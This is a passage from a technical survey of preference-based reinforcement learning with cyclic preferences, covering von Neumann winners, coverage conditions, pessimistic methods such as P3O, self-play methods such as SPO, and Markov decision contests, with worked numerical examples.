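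A linear programme is impractical when the set of responses is almost unlimited, so developers approximate the equilibrium by self-play. The model repeatedly shifts probability towards responses that do well against its own current output. With cyclic preferences these updates can keep circling, like the repeated retraining described earlier. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes two solutions. Swamy and colleagues proved that a uniform mixture of all the policies produced during training approximates the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD adds a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, and its guarantee applies to the final policy.

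The penalty changes the target. If π₀ is the starting model and β sets how strongly preferences affect the policy, the equilibrium of the penalised game satisfies

π*(i) ∝ π₀(i) · exp(β · P(i≻π*)),

where P(i≻π*) is response i's win rate against the equilibrium policy. Suppose A beats B with probability 4/5, the starting model gives each half the time, and β = 5. Reward-based fine-tuning makes A 1,024 times as likely as B, but in the penalised game A is only about 4.5 times as likely. Reward gaps can grow without limit, whereas win rates stay between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues note that using the log-odds of preference as the payoff would restore the agreement with reward maximisation whenever a reward exists.

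### Two games that the data cannot tell apart

When a reward exists, a learner can find the best policy from data that cover only that policy and a reference. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* that the corresponding condition is too weak for games. They construct two games in which the row player chooses a₁, a₂ or a₃ and the column player chooses b₁, b₂ or b₃. Each entry in a game's matrix is the row player's gain and the column player's loss.

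| | Game 1: b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | Game 2: b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a₃ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In Game 1 the equilibrium is a₂ against b₂, because either player would lose 1 by switching alone. In Game 2 the equilibrium is a₃ against b₃, for the same reason.

Suppose the data contain only these two pairs of actions, each with a payoff of zero. Both games fit the data perfectly, and the data include the equilibrium of whichever game is the real one. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the row player's learned probabilities and q₁, q₂ and q₃ the column player's. Zhong and colleagues measure the error by the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. It is

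2 − p₂ − q₂ in Game 1, and p₁ + p₂ + q₁ + q₂ in Game 2.

The two gaps add up to 2 + p₁ + q₁, so at least one of them is 1 or more, even if we repeat the same observations.

These payoffs don't quite correspond to preferences, but changing one entry in each game fixes this. We set the payoffs for a₁ against b₁ in Game 1 and a₂ against b₁ in Game 2 to 0, then convert each payoff x into a win probability of (1 + x)/2. Response 2 now always beats the other two in Game 1, and response 3 does in Game 2. The proof still works, with gaps half as large. The data now consist of response 2 compared with itself and response 3 compared with itself. These comparisons are always ties, so covering only a Condorcet winner provides no information.

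Covering the equilibrium is more useful when the equilibrium randomises. In the running cycle, two draws from the uniform policy can produce any pair, so enough such comparisons reveal the whole matrix. But if a fourth response, D, loses to A, B and C, the equilibrium never uses it. Equilibrium data then contain no comparisons with D, so they would also fit a matrix in which D beats everything.

### The unilateral coverage condition

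To verify that a policy is a von Neumann winner, the learner has to know its win rate against every opponent. In Game 1, this means observing the five action pairs in the row of a₂ and the column of b₂; the other four entries do not affect the verification.

Zhong and colleagues measure unilateral coverage by what they call relative uncertainty. For a game with a single move, an equilibrium (π*, ν*) and features φ(a, b) for each pair of actions, it is

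RU = max{ max over ν of E_{π*,ν}[u(a, b)], max over π of E_{π,ν*}[u(a, b)] },

where u(a, b) = √(φ(a, b)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(a, b)) and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data. One player follows the equilibrium while the other does whatever makes the uncertainty largest. If each pair of actions has its own feature, u(a, b) is 1/√(1 + n_ab), where n_ab is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. In Game 1, RU is then 1/√(1 + n*), where n* is the count of the rarest of the five necessary pairs.

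Their algorithm lowers each estimated payoff by a multiple of u when choosing the row player's strategy and raises it by the same amount when choosing the column player's. It then solves both games. The duality gap is at most RU times the number of features, a logarithmic factor and a constant. They also prove that every algorithm has an expected gap of at least a constant times RU on some game and dataset. Low relative uncertainty is therefore sufficient for a small gap and, in the worst case, necessary. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* reached the same conclusion at about the same time for games without features.

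A preference game is symmetric, so it is enough to consider deviations by one player. Ye and colleagues use the coefficient

C(π*) = max over π′ and P of [P(π*≻π′) − P̂(π*≻π′)]² / E_data[(P(i≻j) − P̂(i≻j))²].

Here P ranges over the candidate matrices, and P(π*≻π′) is the win rate of the target policy against opponent π′. The numerator is the squared error in this win rate, and the denominator is the mean squared error on the pairs in the data. The coverage coefficient for rewards has a similar form, but it uses a fixed reference as the opponent instead of the worst one.

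If every entry of the matrix can vary freely, the coefficient is

C(π*) = max over j of Σ_{i≠j} π*(i)² / w_ij,

where w_ij is again the share of comparisons between i and j. In the running cycle, it is 0.67 when annotators compare all pairs equally often. If the C–A pair has a tenth of the weight of each other pair, it rises to about 2.6. If annotators never compare C with A, it is infinite, although comparisons through B would still link A and C if a reward existed.

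The difference grows with the number of responses. Suppose there are 100 responses with a Condorcet winner, and annotators compare all 4,950 pairs equally often. The game's coefficient is then 4,950, because only one comparison in 4,950 is between the winner and a given opponent. The squared coverage term of pessimistic MLE is 99, because comparing two responses with others also helps to determine the difference between their rewards. The game's coefficient would also fall to 99 if every comparison involved the winner, but arranging this would require knowing the winner in advance.

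### Pessimism over preference matrices

Ye and colleagues combine the game with the pessimism of the previous section. Their offline algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit a preference matrix P̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing from a class of N candidates that need not come from rewards.
2. Keep every candidate whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the n comparisons in the data, come to at most log(N/δ).
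3. Choose the policy with the highest win rate against the worst opponent under the worst remaining candidate, including the KL penalties.

If the class contains the true matrix, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's value against its worst opponent falls short of the equilibrium value by at most

4 √[2 C(π*) log(N/δ) / n].

The loss shrinks as 1/√n, as it does for pessimistic MLE, but the theorem requires coverage against every opponent. The class is also usually larger, because log N grows roughly in proportion to the number of free entries.

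Suppose that, in the running cycle, annotators have compared A with B and B with C so often that those two probabilities are known with certainty, but have never compared C with A. Then P(C≻A) could be anything from 0 to 1. Under this kind of pessimism, the worst case is that A always loses when C is the opponent, and that C always loses when A is the opponent.

A policy that gives the responses with probabilities a, b and c is therefore guaranteed to win only a/2 + b/3 of the time against A and 2b/3 + c/2 of the time against C. Giving C does not help, and with c = 0 the two guaranteed win rates are equal when a = 0.4 and b = 0.6.

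| Policy | Guaranteed win rate | True lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always B | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| A with 0.4, B with 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The max-min policy plays A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, and it wins at least 40% of the time whatever the missing entry is. Pessimistic MLE chooses A from the same data. The uniform policy would be better still, but establishing this requires data comparing C with A.

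A few comparisons of the missing pair help this method much more than they help the MLE. If the C–A pair has a tenth of the weight of each other pair, about 48 of 1,000 comparisons are of that pair. An ordinary 95% interval for P(A≻C) then runs from about 0.20 to 0.47, assuming the labels split in their expected proportions. Ignoring the smaller errors in the other two entries, the pessimistic policy chooses A 26% of the time, B 28% and C 45%, and its guaranteed win rate is 0.47. With more data, this policy approaches the uniform policy, while the maximum likelihood reward still ranks A first.

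*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism to comparisons labelled by the party, or group of people, that made them. Its method estimates a preference matrix for each party, combines the matrices, and chooses a pessimistic von Neumann winner, with a performance guarantee for finite samples. Each party's preferences may contain cycles. Because each party has a separate matrix, a developer can decide how much each one counts, rather than letting that depend on how many comparisons it supplied.

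Party labels can also narrow the possible values of a missing entry if each party has a consistent ranking. In the running cycle, the group that ranks the responses in the order A, B, C prefers A to B and B to C, so it must prefer A to C. The other two groups' answers don't show whether they prefer A or C, so P(A≻C) is at least 1/3. The pessimistic policy now gives A two thirds of the time and B one third, and its guaranteed win rate rises from 0.40 to 0.44.

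But looking for a von Neumann winner does not always identify a compromise. In an example from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, half the population assigns A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, 1/2 and 1. Averaging the two preference matrices gives 1/2 in every entry, so every policy is a von Neumann winner. To single out B, which gives both halves a reward of 1/2, the learner has to estimate each half's rewards and combine them with a rule that favors equality.

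Ye and colleagues doubt that unilateral coverage is realistic for language models. They cite a training run by Bai and colleagues in which the trained model's probability for a response was, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times the starting model's. They also compared the responses of two Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, on 15,000 prompts and found an average KL divergence of 456.4. Data from one model may therefore contain almost nothing that the other would produce. They conclude that the coverage coefficient is probably extremely large and that a learner is unlikely to find the optimal policy from a fixed dataset.

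They instead collect new comparisons during training. The main policy plays the equilibrium of the current estimate, and a second policy is chosen to give responses whose results against the main policy are most uncertain. In practice, the second policy samples four responses from the first and picks the best. After three rounds, the model won 78% of comparisons with a model trained offline by IPO, a relative of direct preference optimisation. The preference model that judged these comparisons had also supplied the training labels, so the result shows better optimisation of that model's preferences, not necessarily of people's.

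### Responses missing from the data

In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) show that simple pessimism can work badly when coverage fails. In their example, y₁ beats y₂ every time, and the data contain no comparisons with a third response, y₃. The pessimistic policy still gives y₃ half the time and y₁ the other half.

This happens because the opponent may choose y₃. In the worst case y₃ beats y₁ and y₂ every time, so only y₃ itself has a guaranteed win rate above zero against y₃, since a tie counts as half a win. The policy also has to do well against y₁, and there the worst case is that y₃ always loses. A policy that gives y₁ with probability a and y₃ with probability c therefore guarantees a win rate of only a/2 against y₁ and c/2 against y₃. Setting a = c = 1/2 guarantees 1/4, and no other policy guarantees more.

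The true result can be much worse than always choosing y₁. If y₁ beats y₃ with probability γ, it beats the pessimistic policy with probability 1/4 + γ/2, or 3/4 when γ is 1. (The paper gives 1/2 + γ/2, which overlooks that y₁ only ties with itself.)

The problem gets worse as more responses lack comparisons. Suppose the data determine the running cycle exactly, but there are k other responses that nobody has compared with anything. The pessimistic policy gives each of these k responses probability 1/(k + 1) and splits the remaining 1/(k + 1) equally among A, B and C. With nine uncompared responses, vastly fewer than a language model can produce, 90% of the policy's output consists of responses that aren't in the data, and its guaranteed win rate is only 5%.

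Pessimism over rewards avoids this problem because an unseen response gets a low worst-case reward relative to a reference in the data. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the non-transitivity of general preferences, but it can arise without cycles. Even if every candidate matrix came from a Bradley–Terry reward, the reward of y₃ could be very high when the opponent uses it and very low when the policy does, and the half-and-half policy would still be optimal in the limit. The problem arises because the opponent may use responses outside the data, whereas pessimistic MLE compares each policy with a fixed reference.

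Their remedy restricts the opponent to a set of policies that the data cover. For any two policies π and π′ in this set, any two candidate matrices P₁ and P₂ and a constant K of at least 1,

E_{i∼π, j∼π′}[(P₁(i≻j) − P₂(i≻j))²] ≤ K · E_{i,j∼π_data}[(P₁(i≻j) − P₂(i≻j))²].

On the right-hand side, i and j are independent draws from π_data, the policy that generated the responses in the data. A policy satisfies this condition if it gives each response at most √K times as often as π_data does. In the example with y₃, the opponent can now choose only y₁ or y₂, so the learned policy always chooses y₁.

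The guarantee is that the learned policy's true win rate against any covered policy is at least

1/2 − 2√(Kε),

where ε is the largest average difference between two candidate matrices on pairs drawn from π_data. To see why, consider the covered policy that truly wins at least half the time against every other covered policy. The candidates nearly agree on its win rates, so its worst-case value is close to 1/2. The learned policy has at least as high a worst-case value, and the true matrix is one of the candidates, so its true win rate can't be lower than this value.

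This guarantee doesn't require unilateral coverage, but it is weaker, because an uncovered response may still beat the learned policy every time. The error term also shrinks slowly. If competitors may give a response up to four times as often as it appears in the data, K is 16. The candidates' average difference must then be below 0.00016 to guarantee a win rate of 0.4.

The remedy handles missing responses but not missing pairs. In the running cycle without C–A comparisons, all three responses appear in the data, so restricting the opponent to these responses leaves the policy at 0.4 and 0.6. If annotators compare A with B and B with C equally often, two responses drawn independently from the data are A and C with probability 1/8. The candidates can disagree completely about that pair, so ε is 1/8, which makes the guaranteed win rate negative even with K = 1.

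### P3O and its experiments

Gupta and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, P3O. They first fit a preference model by maximum likelihood. They then train the policy to raise its win rate against an opponent under the preference model, while training the preference model to lower that win rate. One penalty keeps the preference model close to its original fit on responses from the data, and another keeps the policy close to its starting point. The opponent is a moving average of the policy's past versions, which a parameter α can pull towards π_data. A variant, PRPO, replaces the general preference model with a Bradley–Terry reward.

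Because of these approximations, the theorem's guarantee doesn't carry over to P3O itself. The algorithm replaces the strict limit on opponents with KL penalties, and it maximises an upper bound on the intended objective, though the two may not have the same maximum.

They tested the objective in a game with three responses, where they could solve it by exhaustive search. They varied one response's frequency in the data from 0 to 20%. When the equilibrium rarely used that response, the version with α = 0.1 did consistently well against covered opponents, especially when the response was almost absent from the data. When the equilibrium favoured the rare response, ordinary estimation without pessimism could do better, because even a few comparisons were enough to show that the response was strong.

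The language-model experiments covered two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and helpful dialogue. For summarising, a 770-million-parameter policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter preference model. For dialogue, both models had 8 billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged each policy's responses against those of the starting model.

On summarisation, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates than direct preference optimisation, the standard policy-gradient method REINFORCE, and Nash-EMA, which solves the preference game without pessimism. Direct preference optimisation also got substantially worse with prolonged training. On helpfulness, Nash-EMA matched P3O's win rate against the starting model and beat it in direct comparison. But Nash-EMA's responses, like REINFORCE's, were 40 to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO, and more than half were lists. When conciseness was also a judging criterion,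 P3O and PRPO won by a wide margin.

This is good evidence that pessimism limits the exploitation of errors in a preference model. It is weaker evidence for restricting the opponent, because Gupta and colleagues set α to zero in both language-model tasks, where they reasoned that the starting model and the data policy were similar enough to keep the opponent near the data. P3O also outperformed PRPO, which they take as a sign that general preference models have an advantage over rewards. That advantage need not involve cycles, since a model that takes both responses as input may also be more accurate when preferences are transitive.

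### Corrupted labels and several objectives

The guarantees so far assume that no one has tampered with the labels. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) let an attacker change a fraction ε of the data arbitrarily. They consider several agents acting in a shared environment and measure the Nash gap, the total that the agents could gain by each changing strategy alone. If the data cover every direction of the feature space, the part of the gap due to corruption grows almost in proportion to ε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and one agent's deviations from it at a time, their method's bound grows like √ε. Ignoring constants, corrupting 1% of the data then adds about 0.1 to the bound instead of 0.01.

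Both methods are computationally intractable, so Nika and colleagues also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which the agents may coordinate and none gains by committing in advance to a different strategy. They give a faster algorithm for these equilibria, with a bound that also grows like √ε. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average behaviour in a coarse correlated equilibrium is already a Nash equilibrium strategy, so nothing is lost by using the weaker concept.

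Their results don't cover cyclic preferences, since each agent's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model with its own reward. But the running cycle shows why weak coverage also makes a preference game easier to manipulate. Suppose the C–A pair has a tenth of the weight of each other pair, and so makes up 4.8% of the comparisons. An attacker who changes 1% of all labels can lower the observed P(C≻A) from 0.67 to 0.46. A then appears to be the Condorcet winner, and a learner that uses the labels uncorrected always gives A. With equal weights, the same attack would lower P(C≻A) only to 0.64, and the cycle would still be visible.

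*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cycles caused by inconsistent rankings on a single objective from those that appear when developers combine several objectives into one number. Both kinds can arise when a language model judges responses against a rubric with several criteria. A von Neumann winner handles the combined preferences but ignores how well a policy does on each criterion.

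In the version of the running cycle with separate criteria, the responses rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity and C, A, B on brevity. The uniform policy wins against A half the time overall, but its win rate against A is 1/6 on accuracy, 5/6 on clarity and 1/2 on brevity.

In this example, no policy can win half the time on every criterion against every opponent. Nothing beats A on accuracy, so a policy's win rate against A on accuracy is half the probability that it gives A. The same holds for B on clarity and C on brevity. The lowest of the three win rates is therefore at most 1/6, and only the uniform policy reaches that value.

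Zhang and colleagues propose the maximum entropy Blackwell winner as the target when there are several objectives. Unlike a Condorcet winner, it is well defined when preferences on those objectives are intransitive. Their algorithm, PROSPER, computes it efficiently and, unlike earlier self-play methods, doesn't need to combine the objectives into a single score.

When used to fine-tune language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on feedback from a language-model judge, PROSPER outperformed every tested baseline on instruction-following and general chat benchmarks. The judge can label any pair of responses, so coverage is limited more by the cost of labeling than by a fixed dataset. Human labels at this level of detail would be harder to obtain, because annotators would have to judge each pair separately on every objective.

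## Preferences over whole trajectories

So far, each comparison has been between two complete responses to one prompt. A robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot in a long conversation acts step by step, and annotators compare whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. We could treat each trajectory as a single response and apply the methods of the previous sections, but the number of pairs grows very quickly with the number of steps. With two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 action sequences, which form 523,776 pairs. Chance also usually affects what follows each action, so a policy determines a distribution over trajectories rather than a single trajectory, and the environment limits which distributions are possible.

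### When an optimal policy exists

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024) start from a preference relation over distributions of trajectories, without assuming a reward. They call a policy optimal if, from every history that can occur, it leads to a distribution at least as desirable as any other policy's.

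When preferences are cyclic, there may be no policy that is optimal from every history. Suppose an agent can stop at once, which produces C from the running cycle, or continue to a state where it chooses between A and B. If we compare policies by win rate, the only policy that no other policy beats from the start is the von Neumann winner, which produces each outcome a third of the time. But once the agent has continued, the best policy is always to choose A, because A beats B. A policy that does this produces only A and C. If it ever continues, it loses to the policy that always stops, because C beats A. If it never continues, it loses to the policy that always produces B, because B beats C.

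Colaço Carr and colleagues show that the same conflict can arise without a cycle. In their example, an agent acts twice, choosing a₀ or a₁ each time. It first sees o₀, and each later observation is equally likely to be o₀ or o₁, whatever the agent does. Let h be the history in which the agent chooses a₀ and then sees o₀ again. If every trajectory in a distribution begins with h, the distribution is better when a₁ occurs more often on average. Otherwise, it is better when a₁ occurs less often on average.

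This ranks all distributions by a single number, so the preferences are transitive. At the start, no policy can guarantee h, so the best policy never chooses a₁. But if h occurs, every trajectory that is still possible begins with h, and choosing a₁ becomes better. These requirements contradict each other, so no policy is optimal.

The missing condition is consistency, which means that if distribution B is at least as good as distribution A, then mixing each with the same third distribution in the same proportions leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever the preferences over attainable distributions are consistent and transitive and rank every pair. One can find it by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action after each history. Consistency ensures that improving the policy after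 one history never makes it worse from an earlier one.

A ranking can meet these conditions even if no reward represents it. For example, a developer might rank policies by expected safety and use expected speed only to break exact ties. An optimal policy then exists, but no reward can represent the ranking, because any fixed reward for speed would outweigh a small enough loss of safety. A ranking that puts every policy with some chance of a disaster below every policy with none also meets the conditions but has no reward. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a reward requires two stronger properties. Mixing must preserve strict preferences as well as weak ones, and if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B.

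The theorem covers policies that can use the entire history. A policy that uses only certain features of the history can be optimal if and only if, at each step, all histories with the same features share an optimal action. These results concern whether an optimal policy exists, and they don't provide a way to learn one from a fixed dataset or live interaction.

### Turning preferences into rewards or a game

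Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, ask when existing reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from preferences. All their methods need live interaction with both the environment and the annotators. The learner can generate missing trajectories and ask the annotators about them, so these methods don't need the coverage conditions for fixed datasets.

If a reward exists, an interface between the annotators and the learning algorithm can turn comparisons into approximate rewards:

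1. Run a random policy once to get a reference trajectory, and keep a set of all candidate rewards.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, check whether the candidates nearly agree on its lead over the reference.
3. If they do, return that lead without asking anyone.
4. If they don't, ask annotators to compare the two trajectories repeatedly, convert the share of wins into a reward difference, and discard candidates that no longer fit.

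The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with real rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in the rewards. The number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of training episodes and is at most about d²/(α²g²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d measures the complexity of the class of rewards, α is the smallest slope of the function σ that links reward differences to preferences, and g is the error the algorithm tolerates.

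If trajectory rewards range from 0 to 10 and σ is logistic, 1/α² is still about 485 million, compared with 16 when all rewards are equal. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope of σ could avoid this exponential growth with the range of rewards.

The reduction also requires knowing σ, and they prove that without it the best policy can be impossible to identify, even if every preference probability is known exactly. In their example, annotators prefer final state s₁ to s₂ with probability 0.7, s₂ to s₃ with probability 0.8, and s₁ to s₃ with probability 0.903. These probabilities fit a logistic σ, but they also fit a σ that rises linearly up to a reward difference of 0.3 and about half as steeply after that.

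| | Reward if σ is logistic | Reward under the other function |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| s₂ | 0 | 0 |
| s₃ | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Gamble: s₁ with probability 0.61, s₃ with 0.39 | −0.024 | 0.005 |

The agent chooses between the gamble and s₂ for certain. The first set of rewards favours s₂ and the second favours the gamble, although both fit the preferences perfectly. (The paper swaps the gamble's two probabilities, which would make s₂ better under both.)

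A second lemma shows that noiseless annotators don't help. Suppose they always prefer s₁ to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, and the gamble gives s₁ or s₃ with equal probability. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 make s₂ the better choice, while rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 make the gamble better. Both problems arise because the gamble's outcome is random. If the agent could choose its final state, it would choose s₁ under any of these rewards.

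The first example also shows that maximising reward and maximising win rate can lead to different policies even when the preferences contain no cycle. The gamble beats s₂ in 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 50.5% of comparisons, so it is the von Neumann winner, but s₂ has the higher expected reward under the Bradley–Terry model. When transitions are deterministic and a Bradley–Terry reward exists, both objectives lead to the same policy.

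For general preferences, including cyclic ones, Wang and colleagues use a Markov game, in which players act over several steps and their actions affect the state. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment and can't see the other's copy. The first player's payoff is the probability that annotators prefer its trajectory to the second player's. At an equilibrium, each player's policy is a von Neumann winner in the original problem.

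If only the final state matters, as when an annotator judges a robot's cleaning by how the kitchen looks afterwards, each player can run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that change between episodes. After each episode, an annotator compares the two final states, and the winner receives 1 and the loser 0. For an environment with S states, K actions per state and H steps per episode, the number of episodes needed is about

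S²KH³/ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors, with one comparison per episode. The resulting policy wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of the time against any other. For environments with infinitely many states but transitions that are linear in d known features, the bound is about d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷. Halving ε then multiplies it by 128, compared with 4 in the finite case.

If preferences depend on the whole trajectory, the learner keeps every environment model and preference model that fits its observations nearly as well as the best one, and uses these models to decide what to explore. The number of episodes again grows like 1/ε², multiplied by terms that measure the complexity of the two model classes. Each class must contain the true model, and the bound doesn't cover computing time.

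### Self-play against recent trajectories

Training two players against each other is often unstable and requires storing two models. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one player is enough. The preference game is symmetric, so two players who start with the same policy and use the same deterministic learning rule would always make the same updates. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), therefore trains one policy against itself:

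1. Sample a trajectory from the current policy.
2. Compare it with a queue of the policy's recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100 of them.
3. Use its win rate in these comparisons as its reward, and divide that reward equally among its steps.
4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Add the new trajectory to the queue, remove the oldest, and repeat.

Dividing the reward equally doesn't change which policies are optimal for it, and it sped up learning in practice.

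In the earlier example of repeated retraining on the running cycle, the policy produced A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C had the highest win rate against the policy's output. SPO takes a small step towards responses with higher win rates, then measures the win rates again, rather than optimising fully for them. If the step multiplies each probability by e raised to the win rate and rescales, the probabilities become 0.508, 0.285 and 0.207. The probabilities may keep cycling, but each response's average probability over all rounds approaches one third.

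In the theoretical version, with K actions and H steps, this average policy approximates the von Neumann winner to within

8H √(log K / T)

after T rounds. With four actions and ten steps, bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes about 890,000 rounds. If one policy beats all others by a clear margin and the others are more evenly matched, the error shrinks faster, like 1/T. Swamy and colleagues also state that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy whenever a reward explains the preferences. The gamble above shows that this can fail when the environment is random.

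The 2024 SPO experiments used simulated preferences. In the first cyclic test, three groups each ranked three options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly across many group sizes, while a policy trained on a reward model usually ended up choosing a single option. The reward model received new comparisons throughout training, so outdated data can't explain the failure.

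The second test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot moving on a plane. Its final position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre won. Every direction therefore lost to another one. Over training, the robot's final positions on average traced a circle of radius 10 around the centre. This is consistent with the von Neumann winner, which by the symmetry of the preferences covers all directions evenly and keeps a minimum distance from the centre. The result shows that the average over training was good, but it doesn't show that any single policy randomised correctly. The practical algorithm returns the best single policy on validation data instead of the average, so the guarantee doesn't apply to that policy.

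When the preferences had no cycles and followed a true reward without noise, SPO matched or outperformed the reward model. When some labels were flipped at random, SPO did noticeably worse in some environments, probably because a fitted reward model averages out noise.

SPO needs live interaction with the environment and a source of preferences that can judge each new trajectory. Swamy and colleagues suggest training a preference model on a fixed dataset to provide these judgements, but they didn't test this. The policy would still generate new trajectories, and the model's judgements could be badly wrong for those unlike the trajectories in the dataset.

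### Markov decision contests

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) compares single moments instead of whole trajectories. In its model, the Markov decision contest, a moment is a state s and the action a taken there. The margin M((s, a), (s′, a′)) is positive if the first moment is preferred, and it changes sign when the two are swapped. For example, M can be the probability that the first moment is preferred, minus 1/2. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 possible moments and 190 pairs of different moments, however long the agent acts.

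Let x_π(s, a) be the long-run share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. A policy π is optimal if, for every other policy π′,

Σ x_π(s, a) · x_π′(s′, a′) · M((s, a), (s′, a′)) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of moments. In other words, a random moment from π does at least as well on average as a random moment from π′. If M is a difference of rewards, this is the ordinary problem of maximising average reward. The theory assumes that, under any fixed deterministic rule, the agent eventually settles into one set of states regardless of where it starts.

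An optimal policy doesn't need memory. Only the long-run shares matter, and for any history-dependent policy with well-defined shares, a stationary policy that chooses a in state s with probability

x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′)

has exactly the same ones. In the running cycle, for example, an agent might produce A, B and C in strict rotation, which requires remembering its last choice. An agent that picks one of the three at random each time spends the same share of time on each, so the two policies are equally good. Unlike in an ordinary reward problem, though, the optimal stationary policy may have to randomise.

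This equivalence depends on ignoring order. Someone who prefers a robot to finish one job before starting another would not consider rotation and random choice equally good. A contest can represent such a preference only if the state records the relevant part of the history. Wang et al. and Swamy et al. allow preferences that depend on the whole trajectory, but their methods may then need policies with memory.

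The contest can also be solved exactly in polynomial time. Colaço Carr and colleagues do this by optimising over the long-run shares. Treating each deterministic stationary policy as a move in a game would instead give 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, moves with 20 states and four actions. The shares must be nonnegative, sum to one and satisfy one balance equation per state, so that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves. Finding the strongest opponent for a given policy is then a linear programme. Its dual, an equivalent maximisation problem, can be combined with the search for the best policy. With S states and K actions, the combined programme has SK + S + 1 variables and 2SK + S + 1 constraints, or 101 and 181 in the example. The transition probabilities and every margin must be known, so this is a planning method that uses no data.

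For larger problems they propose Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI). In each round, it scores every moment by its average margin over moments drawn from the current policy's long-run behaviour. It then adds up the expected scores that follow each action and multiplies the action's probability by an exponential function of this total. After T rounds, it averages the long-run shares from all rounds and returns the stationary policy that has those average shares. No policy can beat the result by an average margin of more than

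4 · M_max · τ · √(log K / T),

where M_max is the largest margin and τ measures how slowly policies settle into their long-run behaviour. The number of states doesn't appear directly, but large environments often have a large τ. This rate requires one further assumption, that the agent's behaviour doesn't settle into a fixed periodic pattern.

With a single state, τ is 1. If we change the running cycle so that A beats B with probability 0.9, M_max is 0.4, and 1,125 rounds guarantee a win rate of at least 45% against any policy. This guarantee assumes the algorithm can compute the scores exactly. The version for neural networks estimates them from samples, which requires live interaction with the environment.

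The choice of M also affects which policy is optimal. If M is the preference probability minus 1/2, the optimal policy can differ from the one with the highest reward even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, as in the gamble above. Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest using the log-odds of preference as M instead, which makes the two policies the same whenever a Bradley–Terry reward exists. Ye and colleagues noted this for single responses. When no such reward exists, the margins can still form a cycle.

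They compared HPI and a variant, HPI-Clip, with SPO on 13 simulated robot tasks, most of them up to 2,048 steps long. In 11 tasks, the margins came from ordinary rewards, so the preferences had no cycles. HPI-Clip learned significantly faster than SPO in seven of these and slower in one, while HPI was faster in six and slower in one.

The other two tasks had cyclic preferences, and both new methods learned faster than SPO in each. In one task, a walking robot's tall postures were preferred to fast ones, fast to stable, and stable to tall. The optimal policy spends a third of its time on each, and the trained policies moved towards this split. To check the results, Colaço Carr and colleagues trained an opponent to beat each policy. This only estimates how far a policy is from optimal, because a stronger opponent might exist.

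The experiments are good evidence that feedback on single steps helps in long tasks, but they don't isolate how well the methods handle cycles. SPO uses only a score for the whole trajectory, which doesn't show which steps were good. When Colaço Carr and colleagues varied the number of steps over which they averaged the scores, averaging over more steps usually reduced performance, including in tasks without cycles.

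They also tested preferences learned from fixed labels. For each task and algorithm, they saved 500 trajectories from a training run that used the true preferences, sampled 100,000 comparisons from them and trained three preference models. The algorithms then learned from these models while still interacting with the simulator. HPI-Clip again beat SPO in seven of the 11 tasks without cycles and lost in one. HPI beat SPO in eight and lost in one, and both methods beat it in the two cyclic tasks. The saved trajectories covered all stages of a successful training run, so these results don't show how the methods would perform if the trajectories came from a policy that never got close to the optimum.

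## Estimators that model the cycles as well as the reward

Self-play methods can handle cyclic preferences, but they don't give each response a score or measure how much of the data a reward could explain. Other methods estimate a reward and model the cycles alongside it. The idea comes from ranking statistics, and researchers have applied it to language models since 2024.

### Splitting the log-odds into rewards and cycles

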